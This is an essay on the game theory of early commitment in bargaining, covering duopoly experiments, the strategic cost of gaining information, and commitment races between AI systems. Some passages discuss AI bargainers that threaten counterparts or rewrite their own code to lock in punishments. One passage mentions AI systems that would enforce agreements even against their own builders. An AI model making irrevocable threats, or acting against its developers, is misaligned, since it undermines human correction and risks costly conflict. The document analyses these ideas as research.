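Dewit and Leahy found that whether committing early pays also depends on what a firm fixes when it moves early. In one version of their model, an early investor fixes the amount at once. If demand is predictable, both firms invest early. With more uncertainty, one leads and the other waits, and with more still, both wait. In another version, each firm first commits only to a time for investing, and its rival sees this before either settles on an amount. Then either both invest early or both wait, because a firm that expects to fall behind can announce that it will invest early too, which makes the other scale back its plans.

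In a case from the chemical industry, Kerr-McGee announced its investment plans before Du Pont had completed an expansion, and Du Pont had to revise its plans. Du Pont had moved first but had not yet committed to the size of its expansion. A bargainer that starts early but leaves its demand open is in much the same position.

### What people do when they can choose

Huck and colleagues tested Hamilton and Slutsky's model in November 1998 and published the results in 2002. Seventy students at Humboldt University in Berlin played firms in the market described above and earned real money. A computer paired them with a new random partner each round. Thirty students chose among 13 outputs, from 3 to 15, for 30 rounds, and the other 40 chose among only 6, 8 and 12 for 10 rounds.

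The predicted pattern, with one leader at 12 and one follower at 6, appeared in about 5% of pairings in both versions. In the larger game, students committed early 61% of the time, but fewer than one in ten of those commitments were to 12. They chose 8 and 10 most often. In the smaller game they waited 66% of the time, and 45% of pairings ended in the Cournot outcome. Clashes between two would-be leaders were rare. The table shows what the main first-period choices earned on average.

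| First-period choice | Larger game | Smaller game |
|---|---|---|
| **Commit to 6** | 55.0 | 59.3 |
| **Commit to 8** | 59.4 | 61.3 |
| **Commit to 10** | 52.2 | not available |
| **Commit to 12** | 32.5 | 51.8 |
| **Wait** | 53.5 | 62.6 |

Claiming the leader's full share was the worst of these choices in both games. A moderate early commitment did best in the larger game, and waiting did best in the smaller one.

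Would-be leaders did badly largely because followers punished them. In the smaller game, followers gave the best reply of 6 only 10 of the 27 times a leader committed to 12. A follower who answered with 8 lowered its own profit by 4 units and the leader's by 24. Punishment became more common with experience. In the larger game, followers would have maximized their profit by cutting output by half a unit for each extra unit the leader produced. They cut it by about 0.15 on average in the first 15 rounds, and raised it by 0.44 per extra unit in the last 15. One student began by committing to 12 but chose 8 in every one of the last ten rounds.

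Dislike of unequal outcomes would explain the punishment. Carvalho and Santos-Pinto (2013) offer another account of the results, in which players think only a few steps ahead and sometimes make mistakes. With a realistic number of steps, their model rules out Stackelberg's outcome and produces both Cournot outcomes and early commitments between 8 and 12. A counterpart that hasn't thought far enough ahead might learn to give way to a leader, whereas one that resents a small share might not. Punishment grew with experience, which suggests to me that resentment was at least part of the cause.

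Later experiments made it clearer which firm should lead, but with limited success. Fonseca, Huck and Normann (2005) gave one firm lower costs, which should have made it the natural leader. Most subjects committed early, but Cournot outputs were again the most common. Fonseca, Müller and Normann (2006), in *Endogenous timing in duopoly*, had firms announce when they would produce before they chose how much. Theory predicts that both will produce early. With random partners, the way people behaved once the timing was set made the choice of timing more like a coordination problem in which the two firms could settle on either period.

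*Endogenous Price Leadership with Asymmetric Costs* (2019) reports an experiment in which 144 participants, acting as firms, set prices instead of outputs. Following earns a firm more than leading, but leading still earns more than choosing at the same time, so both firms gain if one leads. Yet when partners changed every round, both firms waited in 61% of cases. When partners stayed the same, the low-cost firm led in 44% of cases and both waited in 43%. Participants may have waited to reduce their uncertainty about what the other firm would do, even if leading would have earned them more on average.

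A purely self-interested counterpart would not give up 4 units to punish a stranger it might never meet again, so these experiments provide little evidence about how two such agents would behave with each other. But they suggest that an agent bargaining with people should count fewer of them as responsive than their payoffs alone would imply.

### Agreements that need shared ignorance

Early commitment can also help without making anyone give way. Some agreements are possible only while neither side knows how things will turn out. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a contract before lightning strikes, but not afterwards. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1971 that public information can therefore leave everyone worse off if it arrives before they have shared the risk. Good's theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns someone choosing alone, and an insurer who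 has also heard the news will no longer offer the policy.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies the idea to a possible period of very rapid AI progress. In its main example, the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. They could instead agree in advance to take 5,000 each.

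Suppose each side's utility is the logarithm of what it controls, so that going from 1 unit to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 10,000. The gamble, an even chance of 1 or 10,000 units, is then worth only as much as 100 units for certain, while the even split gives each side 5,000. An agent like the one considered so far cares only about its expected number of units. The gamble gives it 5,000.5 on average, so it gains nothing from the insurance the split provides and has no reason to agree to it.

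For sides that dislike the risk, the possible gain shrinks as the odds become clear. A side with a 90% chance of winning values the gamble at about 3,980 units and would still accept half. Above about 92% it would refuse an even split, and at 99% it would insist on more than 9,100 units. Once it knows it will win, it has no selfish reason to share. Each side may therefore want to sign before it learns more, even though learning more would help it choose if it were acting alone.

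The same change in the odds makes the agreement hard to enforce. A side that becomes confident of winning has a strong reason to break its promise, and no higher authority can hold two great powers to a treaty. Forethought suggests the two sides could grow in step, each watching the other, so that neither gets far enough ahead to win by defecting. It also suggests AI systems that would enforce the terms even against their own builders, and more modest deals that expire or cover only some resources. It considers such power-sharing deals the most promising of the early agreements it discusses, but also the hardest to achieve.

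These reasons for agreeing early do not support making an early demand alone. The agreement helps because each side promises to give up part of what it would have if it won, in return for a share if it loses. A power that only declares that it will take 5,000 units has no such promise from the other side, so it still ends up with 1 unit if it loses. A joint agreement also sets both shares at once, which ensures that they are compatible, whereas an agent that commits alone must guess what the other side will demand.

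The two sides still have to agree on a split. At even odds, each prefers any guaranteed share above 100 units to the gamble, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than 100 to no agreement. Each wants the larger share and could try to get it by committing first.

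## How a counterpart can exploit an agent that waits

Getting free information before choosing never lowers a lone decision-maker's expected payoff, but it can hurt a bargainer, because the counterpart may know or guess that the bargainer is informed and therefore demand more.

In the two-firm market from the previous section, for example, each firm makes 8 units and earns 64 when neither sees the other's output. A second firm that is known to see the first's output earns only 36. The first firm then makes 12 units, but only because it knows the second will see them and cut back. Once the first firm has chosen 12, seeing that output does help the second firm, which would earn only 32 if it still made 8.

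*Information geometry of noncooperative games* (2013) uses this kind of game, where moving first is an advantage, to introduce the idea that information can have negative value. Bassan, Gossner and Zamir (1997), in *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, show by examples that almost any pattern is possible. Information can help both players, help only the one who receives it, help only the one who doesn't, or hurt both. The exception is games of pure opposition between players who share the same beliefs, and even a small departure from either condition can give a player reason to refuse information. According to Bassan and his co-authors, the effect of information depends on what the players know about each other's knowledge. The second firm would lose nothing by looking if the first never suspected it, because the first would then still make 8 units.

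### The penalty for looking first

DiGiovanni's *Taboo “equilibrium”* describes how this could happen between two AI systems, Alice and Bob, that bargain through programs. A program is a conditional commitment that the other side can inspect, and its demand can depend on what the counterpart has done. Alice has registered her program on a server that both trust. Bob can read it before he commits to his own, which would let him choose a compatible demand and avoid conflict.

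If Bob reads Alice's program before committing, he probably does so to fit his demand to hers, which suggests that he will concede to whatever he finds. Alice therefore has a reason to add a clause that demands more from anyone who reads the program first. Bob can predict this without reading it. He can read the program, which avoids conflict but makes a worse deal more likely, or commit without reading it, which risks conflict but gets him a better deal if Alice's demand is compatible with his.

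Suppose Alice's program demands 70 of the 100 units if its counterpart has looked. If the counterpart has not looked, it demands 50 with probability *s* and 70 otherwise. If Bob looks, he takes the remaining 30. If he demands 50 without looking, he gets 50*s* on average, so committing without looking is better when *s* is above 0.6. If he also loses 50 units in a conflict, his average from not looking is 100*s* − 50, and *s* has to be above 0.8. In general, if he loses *c* units in a conflict, *s* has to be above (30 + *c*)/(50 + *c*), which is 0.96 when *c* is 450.

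The table shows what Bob gets on average when *s* is 0.7 and conflict leaves him with 0.

| Bob's choice | Average units |
|---|---|
| **Demand 50 without looking** | 35 |
| **Look, if Alice does not penalize it** | 44 |
| **Look, if Alice penalizes it** | 30 |

Alice's penalty turns Bob's 9-unit gain from looking into a 5-unit loss. He could also have secured 30 units by asking for 30 without looking, so under the penalty the information is worth nothing to him.

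Bob may doubt that Alice's program contains such a clause. If he gives it probability *q*, looking is worth 44 − 14*q* on average, so he should still look unless *q* is above about 64%.

Alice can penalize looking only if she can detect it, for instance from the server's access records. Alternatively, DiGiovanni points out that she could watch the server, wait until Bob has looked, and then lock in a program that makes high demands of everyone. If she can tell whether Bob's choice of program depended on her demands, basing the penalty on that is more reliable than basing it on whether he looked.

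Alice also has to be right that a counterpart that has looked is likely to concede. Demanding 70 from it is better for her than demanding 50 only if the chance that it concedes is above 5/7, or about 71%. And she gains from the penalty only if Bob looks in spite of it. When *s* is 0.7, if Bob doesn't look and demands 50, she averages 35 units. If he knew that she didn't penalize looking, he would look, and she would average 56. So Alice could gain by assuring Bob that it is safe to look, but he can't check this by reading her program, because reading it is what she might penalize.

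DiGiovanni claims only that even agents with excellent powers of commitment have no guaranteed way to make their demands compatible. Bob would face the same problem if he committed, without looking at Alice's strategy, to a program that lowers its demand whenever the two demands clash, because Alice could demand more from programs of that kind too. Bob would also find *s* hard to estimate, because Alice's past decisions may come from dealings with much lower stakes, and she may have changed her view of other bargainers since. He would have to look at her present strategy to learn more about it.

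### Experiments with the choice to look

*Do People Make Strategic Moves?* (Poulsen and Roos, 2009) reports the closest laboratory test. In 2006, 254 people recruited at the University of Copenhagen divided 100 points in pairs, for 15 rounds with changing partners. Player A made a demand, then player B did, and both got nothing if the demands added up to more than 100. In most versions, B could choose whether to see A's demand first. In one of these, A learned B's choice before making a demand, and in another A did not. In a third version, B always saw A's demand.

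| | A's average demand | B's average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| **B chose to look, and A knew** | 63.3 | 31.2 |
| **B chose not to look, and A knew** | 49.6 | 46.3 |
| **B chose to look, and A did not know** | 59.9 | 33.7 |
| **B chose not to look, and A did not know** | 59.9 | 21.4 |
| **B always saw the demand** | 60.2 | 34.6 |

When A knew whether B had looked, B earned about 15 points less by looking. A demanded exactly 50 from about 90% of the Bs who stayed blind, so *s* in this experiment was close to 0.9, far above the 0.6 at which blind commitment becomes worthwhile.

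The players took a while to discover this. More than 60% of the B players looked in the first round, but fewer than 15% were still looking by the end. When A could not observe the choice, most B players looked from the start. *Learning to Make Strategic Moves* (Poulsen, 2007), an earlier account of the same experiment, attributes the slow learning to people's habit of treating information as good, which serves them well in most everyday decisions.

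When A knew that B had looked, the pair reached a deal 76% of the time, compared with 93% when B had not looked. Many B players answered a high demand by asking for more than was left, so both sides got nothing. A self-interested B would have taken whatever A left, but that would have earned about 37 points on average, less than the 46 that B players earned by not looking.

These results support DiGiovanni's conclusion better than the reasoning behind it. DiGiovanni reasons that Alice demands more because Bob's decision to look suggests that he will concede. If the A players had reasoned this way, they should have demanded more from someone who chose to look than from someone who saw the demand automatically. They did demand slightly more, 63.3 against 60.2, and Poulsen thinks they may have taken the choice as a sign that B would give way. But Poulsen and Roos found that the difference could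 easily be due to chance. Most of the penalty seems to have come from A knowing that B would see the demand before replying.

*Information acquisition in the ultimatum game* (Poulsen and Tan, 2006) tested a milder version of the problem. A proposer offered a division of a sum of money, and a responder either accepted it or left both with nothing. The responder fixed the smallest offer they would accept beforehand, and the proposer could learn this figure at no cost before making an offer. A proposer who cares only about money should look and then offer exactly the minimum, so a responder who expects this should insist on nearly everything.

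As the experiment went on, more proposers looked at the free information, and more of them used it to maximize their earnings. But most informed proposers still refused to offer more than half, and a substantial share of proposers never looked, so the option of free information left proposers only slightly worse off. Poulsen and Tan (2004), in *Can Information Backfire?*, likewise report that responders gained less than theory predicts.

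This only partly supports the idea that looking is penalized. Each responder set a minimum at the same time as the proposer decided whether to look, so responders could react to the possibility that someone would look but could not demand more from a particular proposer who looked. The small loss is also not very reassuring for a self-interested agent. A proposer who turned down a responder demanding 70 gave up 30 percent of the money, which a self-interested agent would have taken. If responders had expected every proposer to accept such demands, they would have had good reason to raise their minimums.

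*Information and endogenous first mover advantages in the ultimatum game* (2007) studies the long run with an evolutionary model, in which behaviour that earns more becomes more common. Responders end up with a larger share when information about their minimums is cheaper and more reliable. Proposers as a group do worse because this information is available, even though each proposer gains by using it. An agent that judges by its own success from looking could therefore misjudge how much bargainers of its kind lose by being known to look.

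People can also recognize the strategic value of staying ignorant of facts other than a demand. In *Strategic commitment to forgo information*, Kandel, Mugerman and Winter (2025) showed pairs of participants two games and let each participant decide whether to learn which one they were playing. The participants recognized that giving up this information could lead the other player to cooperate more.

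In some settings, though, a bargainer benefits from being seen to gather information. *Ultimatum Offers and the Role of Transparency* reports an experiment in which the players did not know at first what they would get if they failed to agree. Responders accepted offers more often when they could observe whether the bidder had acquired information, which made the information more valuable to the bidder. Responders may not have penalized bidders for learning about outside options because doing so does not suggest that a bidder will concede to any demand.

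### Counterparts that pretend to be fixed

An agent that waits also learns less if counterparts have a reason to mislead it. A flexible counterpart gains by acting like one that will never change its demand, since the agent will then settle for what is left.

In the earlier mixture, 45% of counterparts are responsive and demand 70 from an agent that has not committed. Of the fixed counterparts, 30% also demand 70. An agent that waits will therefore face a demand of 70 about 62% of the time, but only 27% of the counterparts making that demand are fixed. If the others have not yet locked in their demand and would give way at once to a firm demand for 50, the agent would average about 37 units by standing firm, compared with 30 by conceding. But a responsive counterpart that expects the agent to stand firm has a reason to hold out for a while, and the agent again can't tell whether its counterpart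 is fixed.

*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) models bargaining between two parties, each of which may be obstinate, meaning that it always demands the same share and refuses anything less. A flexible party starts by choosing an obstinate type to imitate. If the two demands are incompatible, the parties enter a war of attrition, in which each holds out in the hope that the other will concede first. A party that reveals its flexibility has in effect conceded.

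Suppose both sides demand 70 of 100 units, each is obstinate with probability 10%, and delay reduces the value of any deal by 4% a month. A flexible party can concede now and take 30. Waiting another month would reduce that 30 by 1.2, while a concession from the other side would add 40. The expected gain from waiting equals the loss if the other side concedes with a probability of about 3% a month. A flexible party would keep waiting if the probability were higher and concede at once if it were lower, so in equilibrium each side concedes at this rate.

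Each side learns very little from holding out at that rate. After a year of deadlock, the probability that the other side is really obstinate has risen from 10% to about 14%. After two years it is about 21%, and a deal is worth only 38% of its initial value. Each side becomes certain after almost six and a half years, when every flexible party has given in. On average, a flexible party gets 30 units, exactly what it would have got by conceding on the first day.

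The initial 10% matters a great deal. Abreu and Gul prove that delay disappears in the limit as obstinacy becomes very rare. If there is also a wide range of obstinate types to imitate, the parties' shares depend on their patience, and two equally patient parties split evenly. *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption* (Pei and Vairo, 2024) shows that costly delay can occur even when obstinacy is rare, if the buyer does not know the seller's production cost. This happens when the possible costs are far enough apart and the seller is likely enough to have the low one. The buyer may then offer a price that only a low-cost seller would accept, and a high-cost seller has to hold out to show that its cost is high.

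In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer (2015) added obstinate types to a laboratory version of Abreu and Gul's game, and subjects imitated those types by copying their demands. The results matched the theory qualitatively, so they support the incentive to imitate more than any precise prediction about how long a deadlock will last.

When flexible counterparts pretend to be fixed at 70, a waiting agent can still get 30 units by conceding, but it loses much of its chance to get more because flexible counterparts no longer reveal themselves. If the agent commits early and flexible counterparts can see the commitment, they gain nothing by pretending, but the agent still ends up in conflict with a counterpart that really is fixed at 70.

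### How a waiting agent can protect itself

The simplest defence is to look in secret. If Alice would catch Bob with probability *q*, the same calculation as before applies, and at *s* = 0.7 he should look as long as *q* is below about 64%. But this assumes that Alice doesn't change what she demands from counterparts she believes to be blind. If she suspects that most of them have looked, she can demand 70 from everyone.

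Something like this happened in Copenhagen. When A could not observe the choice, B looked 82% of the time, and A demanded about 60 from everybody. B still did better by looking than by staying blind, because blind demands of about 50 often led to conflict. But secrecy works best for a bargainer who is not expected to look, and even the players who looked earned about 13 points less than those who could show that they had not looked.

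In DiGiovanni's general model of AI bargaining, an agent can instead close its information channels to show that it is uninformed. Suppose an agent plans to adopt a sophisticated program but cannot yet credibly commit to it. A counterpart might use the delay to commit to a high demand, but only if it expects this to influence the agent. By closing these channels until its program is ready, the agent tries to show that it cannot be influenced.

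This works only if the counterpart believes that the channel is closed and that the agent has no other source of information. The software in Copenhagen guaranteed this, but a bargainer that could quietly reopen the channel would invite the same suspicion as one that looks in secret. The Copenhagen players also had an even split to settle on. In the game that Stastny and colleagues describe, two reasonable standards of fairness favour different outcomes, so blind demands would probably be incompatible more often.

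Closing the channel can also be a mistake. A counterpart that has already fixed its demand will not react to the agent's ignorance, so the agent gains nothing by closing the channel and loses the whole benefit of waiting, which was 13 units in the first example with fixed counterparts. If the counterpart closes its own channel too, neither side can influence the other or adjust to it, and both may commit to demanding too much.

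The agent may not need to avoid all information about its counterpart. DiGiovanni doubts that a bargainer should expect every fact it learns about the other side's program to leave it worse off. Alice has a reason to penalize Bob for reading her demand, because reading it suggests he will concede. She has no such reason to penalize him for checking whether she has signed a separate, binding promise not to demand more from those who look. Such a promise would let her benefit from Bob feeling safe to look, though she could still demand 70 from everyone.

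Bob's remaining option is to look, but commit to demanding 50 whenever Alice's program has a clause that asks more of him for looking. If she knows this before she locks in her program, she should leave the clause out, because it would earn her 0 instead of 50. Bob does not have to refuse the higher demand every time. If he refuses 30% of the time and otherwise concedes, demanding 70 earns her 49 units on average, slightly less than the 50 she would get without the clause. In Poulsen and Tan's experiment, the proposers who would not offer more than half may have restrained responders in a similar way, though they probably acted from a sense of fairness.

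Refusing hurts Bob if Alice has already locked in her clause or never learns of his refusal. He then gets 0 instead of 30 if he always refuses, and averages 21 if he refuses 30% of the time. DiGiovanni warns against explaining such choices as an agent not wanting to be exploited. Refusing is worthwhile for a self-interested Bob only if he expects it to change what Alice commits to.

If Bob rejects only penalties for looking, Alice can also get around his refusal by dropping the penalty and demanding 70 from everyone. This is better for her than getting 50 if the chance that her counterpart looks and concedes is above 71%. To stop her, Bob would have to refuse any demand of 70, including one from a counterpart that was fixed from the start and never reacted to him. That would effectively commit him to 50, and he would have to do it and let Alice know before she made her own commitment.

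## When both sides can commit first

If an agent can get 70 of the 100 units by committing first, so can its counterpart. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, considers agents that choose actions only by their expected consequences and don't care how their situation came about. He calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats themselves. When two such agents bargain, each wants to commit before it learns what the other has committed to, and the result is a commitment race.

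Kokotajlo thinks reputation usually restrains such agents. Even a purely calculating child won't hand over its lunch money if that would invite more bullying. But reputation matters less when a single bargain outweighs whatever comes after it.

Who moves first in such a race depends on what each agent has learned about the other by the time it chooses, not just on who commits earlier. Suppose the agent commits on Monday and the counterpart commits on Wednesday, but the counterpart doesn't hear of the agent's commitment until Friday. The agent gains nothing from its two-day lead. If the counterpart had instead predicted the agent's commitment a week in advance and adapted to it, the agent would have had the advantage of moving first before it had even committed.

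Two agents that commit before learning about each other can lock in a disaster. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, while the other sets the limit at the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to get.

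Suppose they divide 100 units and the counterpart can use at most 50. Nash's solution gives each side 50. The other solution gives the agent about 67 and the counterpart about 33, so each gets two-thirds of the most it could use. If the agent insists on 67 and the counterpart on 50, each takes the other for a bully and they fight. If the agent instead followed Nash's solution and the counterpart followed the other, they would ask for only 83 units between them.

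One objection is that intelligent agents would see this coming and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that they may face pressure to commit before they are wise enough to choose well. Both would be better off if they learned more first, but each gains by committing a little sooner than the other. Another objection is that threats and costly fights are rare among people today. He answers that an AI system could bind itself just by changing its code, that others could verify this more easily, and that reputation and fear of retaliation might restrain it less. He hopes that any system foolish enough to fall for such reasoning would also fall for many other bad arguments and so be harmless, but he wouldn't count on it. He isn't certain that commitment races are a serious problem, but he thinks the stakes justify much more work on them.

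### The commit-or-wait game

In the simplest version of the race, each party can either commit now to demanding 70 or wait. If both wait, they split the 100 units evenly. If only one commits, the other learns of it and takes the remaining 30. If both commit, each loses *c*.

| | Counterpart waits | Counterpart commits |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent waits** | 50, 50 | 30, 70 |
| **Agent commits** | 70, 30 | −*c*, −*c* |

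If the counterpart commits with probability *p*, waiting is worth 50 − 20*p* to the agent and committing is worth 70 − (70 + *c*)*p*. These are equal when *p* is 20/(50 + *c*). The game has a symmetric equilibrium, in which each side commits with that probability, and two others in which one side commits and the other waits. As with Hamilton and Slutsky's firms, nothing determines which of two identical parties should wait, so the symmetric equilibrium is the natural one to examine.

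| Loss in conflict (*c*) | Each commits | Conflict | Average for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 40% | 16% | 42 |
| **50** | 20% | 4% | 46 |
| **450** | 4% | 0.16% | 49.2 |

When *c* is 0, this is the game of Chicken from the start, and by racing to commit, each party loses 8 of the 50 units it would have had if both had waited. A larger *c* leaves both better off on average, because they gain more from the commitments it deters than they lose from the damage it adds.

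These averages assume that each party knows how likely the other is to commit. Suppose *c* is 50, the break-even point is 20%, and each party thinks the other will commit 19% of the time. Committing then seems to be worth 47.2 units and waiting 46.2, so both commit and each loses 50. If both had guessed 21%, both would have waited and received 50.

Beliefs that are right on average don't prevent this. Suppose half of all parties think others commit 15% of the time and the other half think 25%. The first half always commit and the second half always wait, so a quarter of random pairings end in conflict. The average payoff falls from 46 units to 25, even though the average belief equals the equilibrium figure of 20%.

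### Will bargainers reach equilibrium?

DiGiovanni doubts that AI bargainers will reach a Nash equilibrium. They could choose among so many conditional commitments that each would be quite unsure what the other had chosen. Penalties for looking first also give each a reason to commit without finding out. An agent that learned enough to make equilibrium a sensible prediction might end up in an equilibrium that was worse for it.

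DiGiovanni argues that a rational agent can't always predict another by asking what it would do in the other's place, because agents can reason in many different ways without making any clear mistake. They probably fall into clusters, and only members of the same cluster can predict each other well by introspection. The economist David Pearce similarly noted in 1984 that predicting others this way means assuming there is only one rational choice. DiGiovanni also finds little support for this method in human behaviour, since people routinely depart from equilibrium even in games with far fewer strategies.

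In the symmetric equilibrium of the commit-or-wait game, each party does equally well by committing or waiting, so neither gains by committing 20% of the time rather than never or always.

DiGiovanni would rather ask what bargainers are likely to believe about each other, and then what each would choose given those beliefs. This approach doesn't automatically predict more conflict, since two parties that both overestimate the danger will both wait. But under this approach the outcome depends on how cautious their beliefs are, which intelligence alone doesn't determine.

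### How a race uses up the value of waiting

Economists have studied a related race between investors. In Pindyck's example, a firm could build a factory now for a gain of $300 or wait a year for news of the price, an option worth $386. Suppose two such firms face a market with room for only one factory. If both try to build in the same year, a coin toss decides which one builds.

If both firms wait, each has a 50% chance at the $386, worth $193. If both build now, each has a 50% chance at $300, worth $150. A firm that builds while its rival waits gets the full $300 and leaves the rival with nothing. Building now is therefore better whatever the rival does, so both firms build now, though each would be $43 better off if both waited.

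Over a longer period, rivals can destroy the whole gain from waiting. Suppose a mine costs 100 to open and would be worth 100 today. Its value grows by 5% a year and the interest rate is 10%, both compounded continuously. A firm with no rivals should wait almost 14 years, until the mine is worth 200, and that plan is worth 25 today. But if one firm plans to open the mine at 200, a rival does better by opening it at 195, and then the first firm prefers 190. The firms keep moving their plans earlier until one opens the mine today and earns nothing.

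Fudenberg and Tirole showed in 1985 that this kind of competition equalizes rents by leading firms to move so early that going first earns no more than going second. Dai and co-authors, who summarize that result, studied the opposite case, in which the second firm to enter has the advantage. Each firm then waits, hoping the other will go first, and both enter too late. In *Option Exercise Games*, Grenadier (2002) criticized the standard theory of investment under uncertainty for treating each firm as if it chose alone. He found, in a model where firms compete in the same market, that rivals dramatically affect when a firm invests.

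Bolivia opened El Mutún, perhaps the largest iron-ore deposit still undeveloped, to private investors in the 1980s. The remote site was so expensive to develop that nobody took it for about twenty years. When commodity prices rose, companies raced for it, and the Brazilian company EBX took it in late 2005, ahead of rivals based in China and India.

Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2010) use that case to introduce a laboratory test in *Preemption Games*. Each investor had a private cost and watched the value of an opportunity change at random, with an upward trend, knowing that it could expire at any moment. The first to invest received the current value minus their cost, and the others got nothing. According to an earlier version of the paper, 72 subjects played in 600 randomly matched groups of three. Competition drastically lowered the value at which they invested, as Anderson and colleagues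 had predicted, and the investor with the lowest cost usually invested first.

Bargaining differs from a race between investors in two ways. The investor who moves first wins outright, but a bargainer who commits first still needs the other side to give way. And if both bargainers rush to commit, both lose, whereas one of two rushing investors still gets the prize. A bargainer who expects its counterpart to commit should therefore wait, even though an investor in the same position should rush.

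For this reason, a race between bargainers may preserve more of the value of waiting. Suppose that if both parties wait, they learn enough to strike a deal worth 60 to each instead of 50. When *c* is 50, each then commits with a probability of only 11% in the symmetric equilibrium, and averages 56.7 units instead of 46. Learning adds 10 units to each party's payoff if both wait, but it raises their average by almost 11 because it also gives them less reason to race. If the better deal were worth 70 or more to each, neither would gain by committing at all. If their beliefs are inaccurate, however, both might still commit and lose everything they could have learned.

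### Commitments that may fail

The commit-or-wait game assumes that every commitment holds. The commitments in Schelling's own examples were less reliable, and economists who formalized his ideas have mostly studied commitments that can fail. Their predictions depend heavily on how a commitment fails.

Dutta's *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011) describes and extends Vincent Crawford's two-stage model from 1982. In the first stage, both parties announce demands without knowing what penalty they would face for backing down. If the demands are incompatible, each party then privately learns its own penalty, which is either zero or more than everything at stake, and decides whether to stick to its demand or accept the other's offer. If both stick, the result is conflict.

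Let *q* be the probability that a party's cost is prohibitive. In Dutta's version, for any *q*, there is an equilibrium in which conflict occurs with probability *q*². If *q* is below one half, so that each party will probably be able to back down, every equilibrium carries some risk of conflict. Each party has a reason to ask for more in the hope that the other will be able to back down.

In Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen's (2008) model, a party cannot back down once it has committed. Each attempt to commit succeeds with a fixed probability *q*, whatever the party has demanded, and a party whose attempt fails is free to accept less. Ellingsen and Miettinen predict that both parties will try to commit to taking everything, which leads to conflict with probability *q*².

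The 100-unit example shows why. Suppose that a party that succeeds alone gets all 100 units, that two parties that both fail split evenly, and that conflict leaves both with 0. If both try, each averages 50(1 − *q*²). If just one tries, the other averages only 50(1 − *q*).

| Chance that an attempt succeeds (*q*) | Conflict if both try | Each gets if both try | A party gets if only the other tries |
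|---|---|---|---|
| **20%** | 4% | 48 | 40 |
| **50%** | 25% | 37.5 | 25 |
| **80%** | 64% | 18 | 10 |

Both parties would get 50 if neither tried to commit, but each does better by trying, whatever the other does. This is because a failed attempt carries no penalty, while a party that holds back gets nothing whenever the other's attempt succeeds. The race is now a Prisoner's Dilemma instead of a game of Chicken. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* summarizes the lesson that clashing attempts may be unavoidable when parties can try to commit only before they negotiate and cannot be sure of succeeding.

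If commitments always succeed and cost a little to make, Ellingsen and Miettinen's prediction changes. Either one party takes everything and the other doesn't try to commit, or both take a large risk of conflict. Losses in conflict have a similar effect. If each party also loses *c* in a conflict, a party that expects the other to try should do so too only when *q* is below 50/(50 + *c*), which is one half when *c* is 50.

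Unreliable commitments can therefore be harder to deter than reliable ones. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* reports a similar pattern for larger groups. Each member can declare the minimum it will accept, and the declaration binds it with a given probability. If agreement must be unanimous, an inefficient equilibrium always exists, and efficient ones exist only if the declarations are reliable enough and the group is small enough. Under majority rule, every equilibrium is efficient.

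Dutta's 2011 paper shows how much the results depend on treating the chance of success as fixed. In many political disputes, each side learns how much it would lose by backing down before either has to decide whether to do so. When the activist Anna Hazare and the Indian government made incompatible demands about an anti-corruption bill, nobody knew at first which side the public would support. Huge crowds then backed Hazare, who stood to lose a great deal of credibility by retreating. The government had less to lose and backed down.

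If costs are either zero or prohibitive, conflict remains possible even when both sides can see them. Dutta proves that when costs can also take any value in between and each side observes them with a tiny error, conflict disappears if both sides face the same cost, or if their costs are independent and tend to be high enough. Parties in Dutta's model have a reason for restraint, because asking for more leaves the other side less to accept and makes it more likely to stand firm. Ellingsen and Miettinen's parties lack this reason, because the other side's chance of success doesn't depend on what they leave it.

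Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, extends this idea to bargaining over many rounds. In each round, both parties announce demands. If the demands are incompatible, either party can concede, at a cost that rises with the amount it gives up. If neither concedes, both announce new demands in the next round, which they can lower at no cost.

Extreme demands fail in this model because they leave the other side no acceptable way to concede. Suppose that backing down carries a penalty of one unit for every unit conceded, that a round of delay makes any deal worth 10% less, and that one party demands all 100 units. The other can respond by demanding 4. If the first party concedes those 4 units, it loses another 4 to the penalty and keeps 92, which is more than the 90 it could get at best in the next round. The second party can't sensibly concede,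 because it would get no units and end up with −4 after the penalty.

If the parties can agree to leave any equilibrium that both find worse than another, they reach a deal in the first round. With equal patience and the costs just given, each gets between about 33 and 67 units. If conceding costs nine units for every unit given up, the range narrows to between 47 and 53, and it approaches an even split as the cost rises further. If conceding is twice as costly for one party as for the other, that party's share approaches two-thirds as both costs rise, consistent with Schelling's idea that weakness can be a strength. Parties that can't coordinate in this way may make incompatible demands for several rounds, but Dutta shows that the delay is limited if conceding is costly enough.

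Dutta's model is the most reassuring of these, but its commitments last only one round, so a party that demands too much can try again with a smaller demand. The result offers little reassurance about two agents that have each irrevocably committed to demanding 70, because they have no next round.

### Before the other side can see it

A commitment has no influence until the counterpart has verified it, and in the meantime the counterpart may make an incompatible commitment, as with Schelling's crossed letters. Suppose each side becomes able to commit on a random day within the next 100 and immediately commits to 70 unless it has already verified a commitment by the other side. Each side loses 50 units if there is a conflict.

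| Days needed to verify | Conflict | Average for each |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2% | 48 |
| **10** | 19% | 31 |
| **50** | 75% | −25 |

A side that never committed would get 30 from such a counterpart. So once verification takes more than about ten and a half days, an agent would do better to let the other side win than to commit at the first opportunity.

A 2025 post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same fact. (ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is AI far more capable than people.) The post concerns distant systems that influence each other only by simulating one another. A commitment cannot influence a system that hasn't yet looked at it. Each system can therefore delay looking, which is its main deadline, until it has thought for as long as it likes and chosen a demand that is likely to be compatible with the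 other's.

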